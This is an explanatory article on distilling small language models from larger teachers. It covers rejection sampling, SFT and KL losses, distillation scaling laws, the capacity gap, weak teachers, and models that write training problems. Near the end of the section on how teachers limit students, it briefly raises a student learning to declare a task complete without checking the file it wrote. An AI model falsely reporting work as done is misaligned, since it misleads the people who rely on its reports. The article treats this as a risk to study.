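# Does a stronger teacher model make a better small student? Model-generated training data for reasoning and tool use

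## How a small model is trained on a larger model's output

Distillation means training one machine-learning model to imitate another. The teacher model supplies the examples, and the student model, which is usually smaller and cheaper to run, learns from them. For language models, the examples are mostly text. The teacher writes solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs, or records of work done with software tools, and the student learns to predict that text piece by piece. The effect can be large. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 1.2 million examples whose solutions came from the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B. The trained model scored 53% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest for high-school students.

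Whether a stronger teacher makes a stronger student depends on what "stronger" means and on which step of the process the teacher's strength affects, so this section describes the steps first.

### From a question to a training example

Someone has to find or write the questions. Guha and colleagues compared dozens of question sources. People had written some of the questions for forums and contests, and language models had written others, either from scratch or from existing web pages and textbooks.

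Suppose a dataset contains this question: "A shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. Maya buys 4 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have left?" The dataset also contains the answer key, 33. A program sends the question to the teacher several times. The teacher picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so its responses differ. Each response contains a reasoning trace (the written steps, also called a chain of thought) followed by a final answer.

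Suppose the teacher generates four responses. Two multiply 4 by 12, subtract 15 and get 33. A third makes a mistake in the subtraction and gets 43. The fourth starts with five boxes, subtracts 15 from 60, then subtracts another 12 without giving a reason, and also gets 33.

A verifier then filters the responses. It can be an answer key, a suite of software tests or another model acting as judge. Here it is an answer key, which rejects the response that ends in 43 because the correct answer is 33. The muddled response passes because the key checks only the final answer. This method is called rejection sampling. *LightReasoner* (2025) describes it as generating several traces and keeping those whose final answers match the known one.

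Some training examples reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so they pass an answer check. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) tested how much harm they do, using multiple-choice questions about dates, where lucky guesses are common. Students trained on all the examples that passed the answer check did 5 to 11% better than students trained on examples that a person had picked for sound reasoning. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between quality and quantity, since the stricter filter leaves fewer examples to learn from. Training data also doesn't have to be verified. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of checking and filtering answers, and none produced a significant improvement.

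The student's training example is the question followed by one surviving response. The rejected attempt and the verifier's verdict stay behind.

### The loss on the teacher's text

The usual training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the training of an existing model on example responses. At each token of the teacher's response, the training program looks up the probability that the student gave to that token and adjusts the student's parameters to raise it. The quantity to minimize is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's text:

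$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the response, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the student's probability. The sum covers both the reasoning trace and the answer, as in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026).

If the student has read "4 × 12 =" and gives "48" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05, it would add 3.0. This amount is the token's surprisal, and the average over tokens is the cross-entropy loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether the solution is correct, so if the muddled pencil solution is in the dataset, the student lowers its loss by learning to subtract the extra 12, just as it does by learning a sound step.

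### A terminal task

Training an agent, a model that acts through tools, follows the same general steps but uses longer records. Agents often work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated software environment (a Docker container), tests and a reference solution.

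Suppose the instruction is to count the lines containing "ERROR" in a log file and write the number to `count.txt`. The teacher produces only text, so it needs a harness, the software that passes its commands to the container and returns the results. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used a harness named Terminus-2 for every teacher and student. Terminus-2 prompts the model for an analysis, a plan and a list of commands, types the commands into the terminal, and sends back what appears on the screen.

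In this invented example, the teacher first prints the top of the log, and the harness returns ten lines, some containing "ERROR" and some "error". The teacher writes that only the uppercase form counts, runs `grep -c ERROR server.log > count.txt`, and prints the new file. The harness returns 17. The teacher then marks the task complete in two consecutive turns, as Terminus-2 requires. The full record, called a trajectory, consists of the instruction followed by the teacher's turns alternating with the terminal's output.

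The tests run only at this point. They check that `count.txt` exists and holds the right number, regardless of how the teacher assessed its own work. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that 3,165 of 11,653 usable terminal trajectories from Claude Opus 4.6, more than a quarter, failed their tests.

The student reads the whole trajectory during training, but the loss normally covers only the tokens that the teacher wrote. With a mask $m_t$ that is 1 for those tokens and 0 for the instruction and the terminal output, the loss becomes

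$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

where $z$ is the full record. The student learns to write the `grep` command and to react to the 17. It gets no credit for guessing the 17 in advance. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) applies this mask to 30,395 demonstrations, and *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) calls it non-negotiable, on the ground that a model that learns to predict tool output will invent results when it should call the tool.

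That warning looks too strong, although masking is still the convention. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned students on 50,000 terminal trajectories with and without the mask on terminal output. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 4.5% with the mask and 4.4% without it, and the 8-billion-parameter student scored 9.2% with it and 7.9% without. After a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, the smaller student scored higher if it had been fine-tuned without the mask (7.2% against 5.6%), while the larger one did slightly worse on single attempts.

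The student's context can also differ from the teacher's. *Terminal-World* (2026) gives the teacher a written guideline for each task but removes it before training, so the student has to learn the commands without it.

All this takes enough compute to keep experiments small. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used 160 GPU-hours each time they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 trajectories.

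### Copying probabilities, and why text is more common

A written response carries only part of what the teacher computed. Before each token, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might open the pencil solution with "First" at 0.6, "Maya" at 0.3 and "The" at 0.1, and any one response shows a single choice. A student can train on the full distribution instead. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

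$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Here $q_t(v)$ and $p_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$ at position $t$. The loss reaches zero only when the two distributions agree at every position. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) combines this loss with ordinary next-token training as $(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the original text and $\alpha$ sets how closely the student follows the teacher. The survey *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses "token-level distillation" for matching probabilities and "sequence-level distillation" for training on whole outputs.

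The two losses are closer than they look. Average the SFT loss at one position over many samples from the teacher, and the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q_t}[-\log p_t(v)] = H(q_t) + \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

The entropy $H(q_t)$ measures how spread out the teacher's choices are, and the student cannot change it. Training on the teacher's unfiltered text therefore pulls the student toward the same target as training on the teacher's probabilities, but with more noise. Rejection sampling changes the target, because the student then imitates only the teacher's outputs that pass the check. A teacher that solves a problem once in four attempts can still supply examples that all end in the right answer.

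Most reasoning datasets consist of text, even though probabilities hold more information per token. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) gives two reasons: companies often do not release the probabilities of their proprietary models, and different model families split text into tokens differently.

Most GPT-5 models reject requests for log-probabilities with the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," as quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. GPT-5.1 was an exception and returned some log-probabilities.

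A teacher and student may have different tokenizers, the programs that cut up the text. In an example from *X-Token* (2026), the student has "Hundreds" as one token, while its teacher has "Hund" followed by "reds". The KL formula compares probabilities for the same token at the same position, but here the two models have no token in common. This obstacle is shrinking. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) made distillation possible between very dissimilar tokenizers, and *CSD* (2026) found that the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at each position were nearly enough, with an average score 1.74% lower than with the full distribution. However, closed models usually don't provide even those 16 probabilities.

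Sometimes the teacher's text lacks the reasoning trace. *TraceForge* (2026) takes the prompts, tool records and answers from the teacher and has a separate model, which learned from the student's model family, write the trace. In all of these arrangements, the student trains on text it did not write. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, the student writes the text and the teacher scores or corrects its tokens.

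### What makes a teacher strong

Researchers rank teachers by size, prediction loss or benchmark score, and these rankings can differ. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers of different sizes on different amounts of text, and three of them illustrate the difference. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. Accuracy is an average over 15 benchmarks.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity | Accuracy |
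|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 billion | 80 billion | 8.4 | 44.9% |
| 8.0 billion | 100 billion | 8.1 | 45.2% |
| 3.8 billion | 300 billion | 8.3 | 45.4% |

The 3.8-billion-parameter model is the smallest of the three, but it ranks second on perplexity and first on accuracy. Its accuracy lead over the middle row is only 0.2 points, which is too small to support a strong conclusion, but it beats the top row on both measures.

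Size is also a poor guide to performance across model families. In the Terminal-Bench 2.0 results that Pi and colleagues list, MiniMax M2, with 230 billion parameters, scores 30.0%, while Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion, scores 23.9%. The sizes of closed models are often not public. Prediction loss is a difficult measure to use too, because perplexities are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers.

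This leaves benchmark scores. For reasoning and tool use, "teacher strength" most sensibly means the teacher's score on the kind of task it is teaching, but the same model can have different scores on the same benchmark. Yang and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at 69.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in their comparison of teachers and at 62.9 among the official leaderboard entries.

### Three ways a teacher could limit its student

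The claim that a teacher "limits" its student can mean that the student never scores higher than the teacher, that weaker teachers produce weaker students, or that the student learns the teacher's mistakes. An experiment can provide evidence about one of these claims without settling the others.

The teacher's score is not necessarily an upper limit on the student's, although Kajitsuka and colleagues draw it as a line labeled "Teacher Ceiling" in their charts. Rejection sampling removes many of the teacher's failures, and the student also has knowledge from its earlier training. But when only correct answers are kept, a problem the teacher never solves adds nothing to the dataset.

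Yang and colleagues collected 8,100 successful trajectories from each of four models on the same tasks. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 20.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when trained on DeepSeek-V3.2's trajectories and 15.5% when trained on Claude Opus 4.6's, although DeepSeek-V3.2 itself scored 39.3% and Claude 69.4%. The stronger teacher therefore did not produce the better student. Both students scored far below their teachers, so the result doesn't refute the idea that a teacher's performance limits its student's. Researchers call it a capacity gap when students get worse past some level of teacher strength.

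Measuring a student's gain also requires its score before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues added these scores to an earlier experiment on five mathematics benchmarks and found that training had made the student worse in most configurations, so ranking the teachers mostly showed which had lowered the student's scores the least.

Test scores alone can't establish whether a student model has learned its teacher's errors. A student could score higher than its teacher on word problems and still occasionally subtract an extra box of pencils, because a training trace with that mistake passed the answer-key check. It could also learn habits that no test in the training pipeline covers, such as declaring a task complete without opening the file it just wrote.

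## Limits measured when a student copies its teacher's probabilities

The simplest argument for a ceiling starts with a student that trains only on the probabilities of one fixed teacher. Once the student's KL loss reaches zero, the two models are the same predictor, so their cross-entropy losses on any text are equal:

$$p_S(v \mid c) = p_T(v \mid c)\ \text{for every token } v \text{ and context } c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L_S = L_T$$

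A perfect imitator therefore ends at its teacher's loss. More of the same training can't lower the loss further, since nothing remains to correct.

The argument assumes that the student learns only from the teacher, because even a small share of human-written text would pull it away from the teacher. It also assumes that the teacher's output isn't filtered, for example by rejection sampling, and that the student has enough parameters and examples to copy the teacher completely, which a small student doesn't. If the copy is imperfect, the student's loss may be higher than the teacher's, or lower if the student fails to pick up some of the teacher's mistakes, so the difference has to be measured in experiments.

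### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran a large set of such experiments, mostly at Apple. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters from scratch on English web text. This stage, called pretraining, comes before any fine-tuning on reasoning or tool use. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities, with no weight on the real next token. Teachers and students trained on different parts of the dataset.

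A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. For ordinary training on real text, the researchers used

$$L(N, D) = E + \big(A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}\big)^{\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$ the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. The other letters are constants to fit.

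The experiments to extend the formula to distillation varied the students and the teachers separately. Six teachers with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, taught students of many sizes under four compute budgets. Other runs kept four students fixed and varied the teachers' size and training data, again under four budgets. Further runs paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. The final fit used 697 distillation runs.

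The runs with fixed students gave a simple result. When the researchers plotted each student's loss against its teacher's loss, the points followed a smooth curve, whether the teacher had reached its loss through size or through long training. A smaller teacher with more training could stand in for a larger one with less. The teacher's size and data therefore enter the formula only through its loss $L_T$:

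$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\,\bigg[1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde L_S}\Big)^{1/f_1}\bigg]^{-c_1 f_1}\,\Big[A'\,N_S^{-\alpha'}+B'\,D_S^{-\beta'}\Big]^{\gamma'}$$

- $L_T$ is the teacher's loss on real text. Everything after it is the amount by which the student misses that loss.
- The last bracket depends on the student's size $N_S$ and its number of distillation tokens $D_S$. It shrinks toward zero as both grow, so an unlimited student ends at $L_T$, as the ceiling argument requires.
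- $1/L_T^{c_0}$ grows as the teacher improves. A better teacher is harder to copy.
- The middle bracket compares the teacher with $\tilde L_S$, the loss that the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. With the fitted constants, it is close to 1 for a teacher far better than the student and about 0.1 for a teacher no better than the student.

The capacity gap arises because a better teacher lowers the first term, $L_T$, but raises the rest of the formula, which is the amount by which the student's loss exceeds $L_T$. Past some point this excess grows faster than $L_T$ falls, and the student gets worse. The researchers had seen this in their runs and chose a formula that would reproduce it, so the formula isn't independent evidence that the gap exists.

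### One student worked through

The paper prints the fitted constants, which makes it possible to work through an example. Take a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. Ordinary training would give it a loss of 2.37. With distillation, the last bracket (including its exponent) comes to 2.26, and the formula gives these results:

| Teacher's loss | Amount by which the student misses it | Student's loss |
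|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 0.02 | 2.42 |
| 2.20 | 0.12 | 2.32 |
| 2.00 | 0.28 | 2.28 |
| 1.90 | 0.36 | 2.26 |
| 1.72 | 0.53 | 2.25 |
| 1.50 | 0.79 | 2.29 |
| 1.22 | 1.36 | 2.58 |

The best teacher has a loss of about 1.72. A shortcut shows where this number comes from. Near the best teacher the middle bracket is 0.94, so one can ignore it and write $K$ for the last bracket. Setting the derivative of $L_T + K L_T^{-c_0}$ to zero gives

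$$L_T^{*} \approx (c_0 K)^{1/(1+c_0)} = (2.549 \times 2.26)^{1/3.549} \approx 1.64$$

which is not far off. A smaller student with less data has a larger $K$, so its best teacher is a weaker one. For a student with 198 million parameters and 4 billion tokens, the full formula puts the best teacher's loss near 1.88.

The bottom of the curve is very flat. Any teacher with a loss between 1.6 and 1.9 leaves the billion-parameter student within about 0.01 of its best result, which is less than the formula's error of around 1%, or 0.02. The downturn for this student is also an extrapolation, because the best teacher, with a loss of 1.72, is stronger than any the researchers trained. Even a model of their largest size trained on their largest dataset (512 billion tokens) would have a loss of about 1.89, and reaching 1.72 would take roughly 80 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

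The last row of the table is hard to believe. The teacher's loss of 1.22 is the constant $E$, the lowest that any model could reach, so this teacher would give the true probabilities of the next token. A student should learn from these at least as well as from real text, which is a random sample from the same probabilities and only adds noise. Yet the formula gives the student a loss of 2.58, well above the 2.37 from ordinary training. I would not use this result to argue that some future teacher will be too good.

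### When ordinary training wins

Distillation doesn't change which functions a student model of a given size can represent. With unlimited real text, ordinary training finds the best of these functions. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation reaches the same loss only if the teacher is the best possible choice for that student, and that the loss is higher otherwise.

The advantage of distillation therefore fades as the data grows. For the billion-parameter student, the formulas give the best distilled model a lead of 0.12 at 20 billion tokens, 0.02 at 250 billion and less than 0.01 at 1 trillion. Larger students need more data before ordinary training catches up.

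If developers have to train a teacher and will use it for only one student, they get a better student by putting the same computing budget into ordinary training. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists, or when it will be used for many students or for other work. Developers of small reasoning models usually use a teacher that someone else has already trained.

### Why a better teacher can be harder to copy

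In all the runs with a capacity gap, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved, meaning that the students matched its probabilities less closely. To find out why this could make them worse at predicting real text, Busbridge and colleagues built an exactly solvable toy model.

The target in this toy example is a sum of infinitely many simple functions, each with its own coefficient. The teacher can use the first $m$ functions and the student the first $n$. The total size of the teacher's coefficients also has a fixed limit. While $m$ is smaller than $n$, the student can learn every function the teacher adds, and both improve. Once $m$ exceeds $n$, the teacher uses part of that total on functions the student cannot represent, so the coefficients of the shared functions shrink. The student copies the shrunken values, and its error rises while the teacher's keeps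 falling.

The explanation depends on the fixed budget, and a large language model may not get worse at simple patterns when it learns subtle ones. Small networks did show a similar effect. On an artificial lookup task, a student network improved and then got worse as its teacher grew wider. The same happened when only the teacher's training data increased, so the teacher's size alone wasn't the cause.

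Researchers knew of the capacity gap long before this. According to the review in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) found that stopping the teacher's training early reduced the gap, and Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) passed the teacher's knowledge through models of intermediate size. Much of this early work was on image models.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* that the best teacher for a language model has about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. They took GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, cut each down to several smaller sizes, and trained the smaller versions with half the loss based on the original model's probabilities and half on real text. A straight line relating teacher size to student size fitted the best pairs almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$).

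That fit is less precise than it looks, because the GPT-2 family had only four teacher sizes and the Pythia family six. Each student was also a cut-down copy of its own teacher, so changing the teacher also changed the student's starting point. A larger test gave results in the same direction. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 28.5% on the knowledge test MMLU with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 teacher and 26.8% with a 13-billion one, though both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The difference was clearer on the reading test DROP, where the student scored 22.5 with the smaller teacher and 18.9 with the larger. Busbridge and colleagues treat the rule as a special case of their law. If all teachers train on the same number of tokens per parameter, loss changes with size, so a rule about teacher size is also a rule about teacher loss.

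### Students that beat their teachers

The distillation law can never give a student a lower loss than its teacher, because every factor in its second part is positive. Yet some students in the same study beat their teachers.

This happened when the student was larger than the teacher and had a moderate amount of data. With more distillation tokens, the student's loss rose again and eventually matched the teacher's. The rise fits the ceiling argument, because a larger student can represent the teacher's function, and enough examples train it to reproduce that function, mistakes included. It is still unclear why the student does better before that point. It may learn the teacher's regular patterns before the teacher's individual errors, so that stopping early leaves out some of those errors.

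The law can't reproduce these cases, but it comes close. When the teacher is weak, the second part is almost zero, as in the table's first row, so the student's predicted loss is just above the teacher's. If the student narrowly beat the teacher, the difference would fall within the law's 1% error. I think the law describes the average student well but is a poor guide to whether a particular student can beat its teacher.

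This effect is called weak-to-strong generalization, a term Burns and colleagues introduced in 2024 for a weaker model training a stronger one. Ildiz and colleagues later proved, for a form of regression, that a student can do better with a teacher's labels than with the same number of true labels. The advantage they proved does not include a faster rate of improvement as the data grows.

### Weak teachers with real text mixed in

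In practice, developers often train a student on real text and a teacher's probabilities together, so the assumption that the student has no other data doesn't hold. Lu and Liu tested this combined training with their 24 teachers and a student of 1.7 billion parameters, which trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web text. For each teacher, they tried six values of $\alpha$, the weight on the teacher's probabilities, from 0.2 to 1.0, and reported the best result. The table shows the change in the student's accuracy relative to ordinary training, averaged over 15 benchmarks.

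| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

Lu and Liu conclude that weak teachers can help and that stronger teachers can be worse. Even the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, which was smaller and less trained than the student, gave a gain of 1.3%. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student gave a gain of 4.3%, while the largest gave 2.8%.

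The second conclusion rests on small differences. The largest teacher also gave +4.3% when it had seen only 30 billion tokens, so the table has two equal peaks far apart. These percentages are relative to the student's average accuracy without a teacher, which was 40.1%, so the students of the two 300-billion-token teachers differ by about 0.6 percentage points. Lu and Liu also trained two models of each size on 50 billion tokens, one as a teacher and one as a baseline. The models in each pair differed only in their random seed, yet their scores were up to 0.7 points apart.

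The results for each benchmark make the comparison look even weaker. About three-quarters of the difference between +4.3% and +2.8% comes from a single test, ANLI R1, which asks whether one statement follows from another. Guessing would score 33.3% on this test. The student scored 32.9% without a teacher, 35.9% with a teacher of its own size and 30.3% with the largest teacher. The differences between these scores may well be due to chance. Without this test, the average gains would be about 4.0% and 3.6%. Scores on several other benchmarks in the average are also close to what guessing would give.

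The choice of $\alpha$ adds to the problem. Each entry in the table compares the best of six runs with a single baseline, and the best of six noisy results tends to be too high. When the researchers chose one $\alpha$ per teacher for all measures, the gain from the same-size teacher fell from 4.3% to 3.2%. The gains from the largest teacher stayed at 4.3% at 30 billion tokens and 2.8% at 300 billion.

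Perplexity, a steadier measure, supports a milder version of the claim. On text like the training data, the student's improvement with the largest teacher fell from 4.3% at 80 billion teacher tokens to 4.0% at 300 billion. On 11 other collections of text, it peaked at 8.9% with 100 billion tokens and fell to 7.2% with 300 billion. About two-thirds of that fall came from two collections of computer code and one of multilingual questions. There is good evidence that a stronger teacher stops helping at some point, but it is less certain that it does harm.

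### What the real text does

Other results support weak teachers better than the +1.3% does. That gain on the benchmarks could be chance, because the teacher made the student's perplexity slightly worse on both kinds of text. A teacher of the student's own size, trained on 30 billion tokens compared with the student's 50 billion, improved the student's perplexity by 0.5% on text like the training data and 1.5% on other text, and its benchmark results by 1.4%. A teacher with the same size and number of tokens as the student, but a different random seed, improved the same three measures by 1.0%, 3.5% and 1.5%.

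These gains require training on real text as well. The smallest teacher with 30 billion tokens had a perplexity of 16.3, while the student had 12.2 after ordinary training. When the student learned from that teacher alone, its perplexity was about 16.0, or 31.6% higher than after ordinary training, which is almost exactly what the ceiling argument implies. When the teacher had a weight of only 0.2, the student's perplexity was 12.3.

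The best weight on the teacher rises with the teacher's quality, from 0.2 for most of the weakest teachers to around 0.8 for the strongest. The mix matters much less for strong teachers. With the largest teacher at 100 billion tokens, pure distillation came within 0.4% of the best mix on text like the training data. *Distillation Scaling Laws* likewise reports that pure distillation did about as well as the best mix.

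Lu and Liu examined about 500,000 single tokens per model to see where the gains came from. On roughly 68% of them, both the teacher and the ordinary student ranked the correct token in their top ten, and distillation changed almost nothing. On the 2–5% where only the teacher did, the distilled student's perplexity improved by 30–40%. On the 2–4% where only the ordinary student did, perplexity got worse by 55–65%. They conclude that a teacher gives the student correct predictions it lacks but makes some of its other predictions worse, and that real text limits this harm.

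That account is plausible, but the method exaggerates both effects. Almost any other model will look better on tokens chosen because the first model got them wrong, and worse on tokens chosen because it got them right. Comparing the first model with a second ordinary student, trained from a different random seed, would show how much of the effect depends on the teacher.

The experiments also qualify the finding that only the teacher's loss matters. It held on text like the training data, where, with a high weight on the teacher, the relationship between teacher loss and student improvement was nearly the same for all four teacher sizes. On other text, the relationship differed by size, and smaller teachers helped more than larger ones with the same loss. Lu and Liu's explanation is that a smaller teacher needs more training tokens to reach a given loss and so has seen more varied text.

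As in Apple's study, extra data reduced the benefit. When the student trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, no teacher with the same amount of data improved the student's perplexity on familiar text by more than 0.9%, and the smallest teacher made it 0.8% worse. Lu and Liu tried only one weight in this test, 0.2, so a higher one might have increased the benefit from the strong teachers.

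### From pretraining to fine-tuning on text

Most of these numbers do not carry over to a small model that learns from written solutions. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to apply to training on sampled text but say they cannot be sure. Their students were also too weak to test on reasoning, and most scored close to zero or chance on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, regardless of which teacher they learned from.

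In pretraining, trillions of tokens of real text are available, and training on enough of them eventually beats learning from a teacher. This finding matters little in practice for long worked solutions and records of tool use, because no comparable supply of real data exists. People rarely write down every step, let alone every terminal command and its output.

The distillation law is also hard to apply to reasoning traces because it needs the teacher's loss on real text that both models predict. Reasoning traces have no such reference text, since many different traces can solve the same problem. A teacher could give a low probability to a person's solution while reliably solving the problem in its own way. The student has also been pretrained before fine-tuning starts, often on far more text than any model in these experiments, so $N_S$ and $D_S$ no longer describe what it can do.

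In Apple's study, students trained only on the teacher's most likely token became overconfident, and more training made this worse. Text from a teacher that always picks its top token would bias students the same way. Random sampling avoids this because tokens appear about as often as the teacher's probabilities imply.

The ceiling argument also applies to training on the teacher's text, as long as no verifier removes the wrong answers. It is less clear whether the capacity gap does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap might matter less for text, because text holds less of the teacher's knowledge than its probabilities do, but they did not test this. However, a long reasoning trace could be hard for a small student in ways that web text is not. Only experiments with such traces can show which effect is larger.

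## Generators as authors of questions and tasks

The students described so far learned from existing web text and a teacher's predictions of it. Training on reasoning and tool use also requires problems, which a model can write. Benchmark scores measure how well a model solves problems, which may be a poor guide to how well it writes them.

### Do better solvers write better problems?

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, compared six models at both jobs, using a benchmark they named AgoraBench. In one test, each generator saw a few sample problems and wrote 10,000 new ones with answers. In another, it answered 10,000 fixed questions. The researchers then trained the same student, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, on each dataset without any filtering. They measured the share of a performance gap that the student recovered:

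$$\text{PGR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{base model}}{\text{reference model} - \text{base model}}$$

The reference model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base model on far more data. If the base model scores 20, the reference 60 and the trained student 30, the student has recovered 25% of the gap.

| Generator | Own average score | New math problems | New code problems | New general instructions | Answers to fixed questions |
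|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 20.6% | 73.6% | 46.1% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 8.9% | 23.4% | 40.1% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 16.1% | 41.9% | 18.0% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.0 | 10.4% | 12.6% | 7.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 9.6% | 58.7% | 6.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 6.5% | 55.7% | 6.2% | 19.4% |

Kim and colleagues found no strong correlation across all their tests between how well a model solves problems and how well it generates training data, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. When the generators answer fixed questions, the quality of their data follows the same order as their own problem-solving scores. The same is true when they write new general instructions, and in math only Claude is out of order. The big reversal is in code, where the two smaller Llama models produced much better training data than the 405-billion-parameter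 one. The smallest Llama also beat the larger Llama models on average in a third test, where the task was to improve existing examples.

Six generators are too few to settle the question, and the math results may understate the differences between them because the student also trained on the 14,856 sample problems, which outnumbered the new ones. The code test had only 874 sample problems. Kim and colleagues also tried to predict the students' gains from properties of the data, such as the difficulty of the questions and the quality of the answers. These properties predicted the gains better than the generator's score did, but they explained only about a third of the variation ($R^2 = 0.325$).

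Since each generator answered its own new problems, a poor result could come from bad questions or bad answers. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (Hui, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) separated these causes. Small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) and large ones (70 or 72 billion) from the Llama and Qwen families rewrote the same questions to make them harder. A single model, Qwen-2.5-72B, then answered both sets, and the researchers trained six students on each set.

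Questions written by the small models produced the better student in 37 of 48 comparisons on math and code benchmarks. On the grade-school math test GSM8K, the average advantage was 1.8 points. Most differences were small and the scores have no margins of error, but the pattern held in both model families. This is fairly good evidence that a model doesn't need to be large to write useful training questions.

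Hui and colleagues think the small models did better because their rewrites were more varied. A large model follows the rewriting instructions closely and gives most of its probability to one next token, while a small model spreads its probability more widely. The measured probabilities confirm that the small models' output was less predictable, but they don't show that this made the questions more useful.

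### Setting and measuring difficulty

A writer can make the earlier pencil problem harder by adding a constraint. If two pencils in each box are broken and Maya gives away 15 good ones, the answer changes from 33 to 25. The writer can also combine the problem with another, for example by asking how much Maya earns if she sells the remaining good pencils for 20 cents each. But if the writer adds that one box came from another shop without giving that box's size, the problem has no answer, which can make it look harder.

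Repeated rewriting can make questions too difficult to be good training data, even when they stay solvable. Hui and colleagues ran three rounds of rewriting. After the third, a judging model rated nearly 70% of the small writer's general instructions "very hard", and students became worse at following instructions and writing code, though their math scores held up. The right difficulty also depends on the student. The two smallest students, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, followed instructions slightly better after training on the large writer's easier questions.

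Researchers can measure a problem's difficulty by having a model rate it, by counting how often a model solves it, or by counting the tokens a strong model uses to answer it. Solve rates depend on which model is tested, and a long response may mean that the problem is tedious or unclear rather than hard.

The difficulty that researchers request is an even less reliable guide to how hard a problem will be for the student. For *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini models write physics problems at three levels of difficulty. Among the "easy" problems, those on postgraduate topics were the easiest for the 7-billion-parameter student, and those on undergraduate topics were the hardest. The researchers suspect that the Gemini models compensated for advanced subjects by asking for very simple steps. Some problems also came with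 notes on mathematical conventions that gave away much of the solution. After the researchers corrected these notes, the trained student's score fell from about 60% to 54%.

### Why very easy and impossible problems teach little

In supervised fine-tuning, an easy problem changes the student little because the student already assigns high probability to the tokens of a good solution. An impossible problem adds nothing to a dataset filtered for correct solutions, and without a verifier it can add a wrong solution that is stated confidently.

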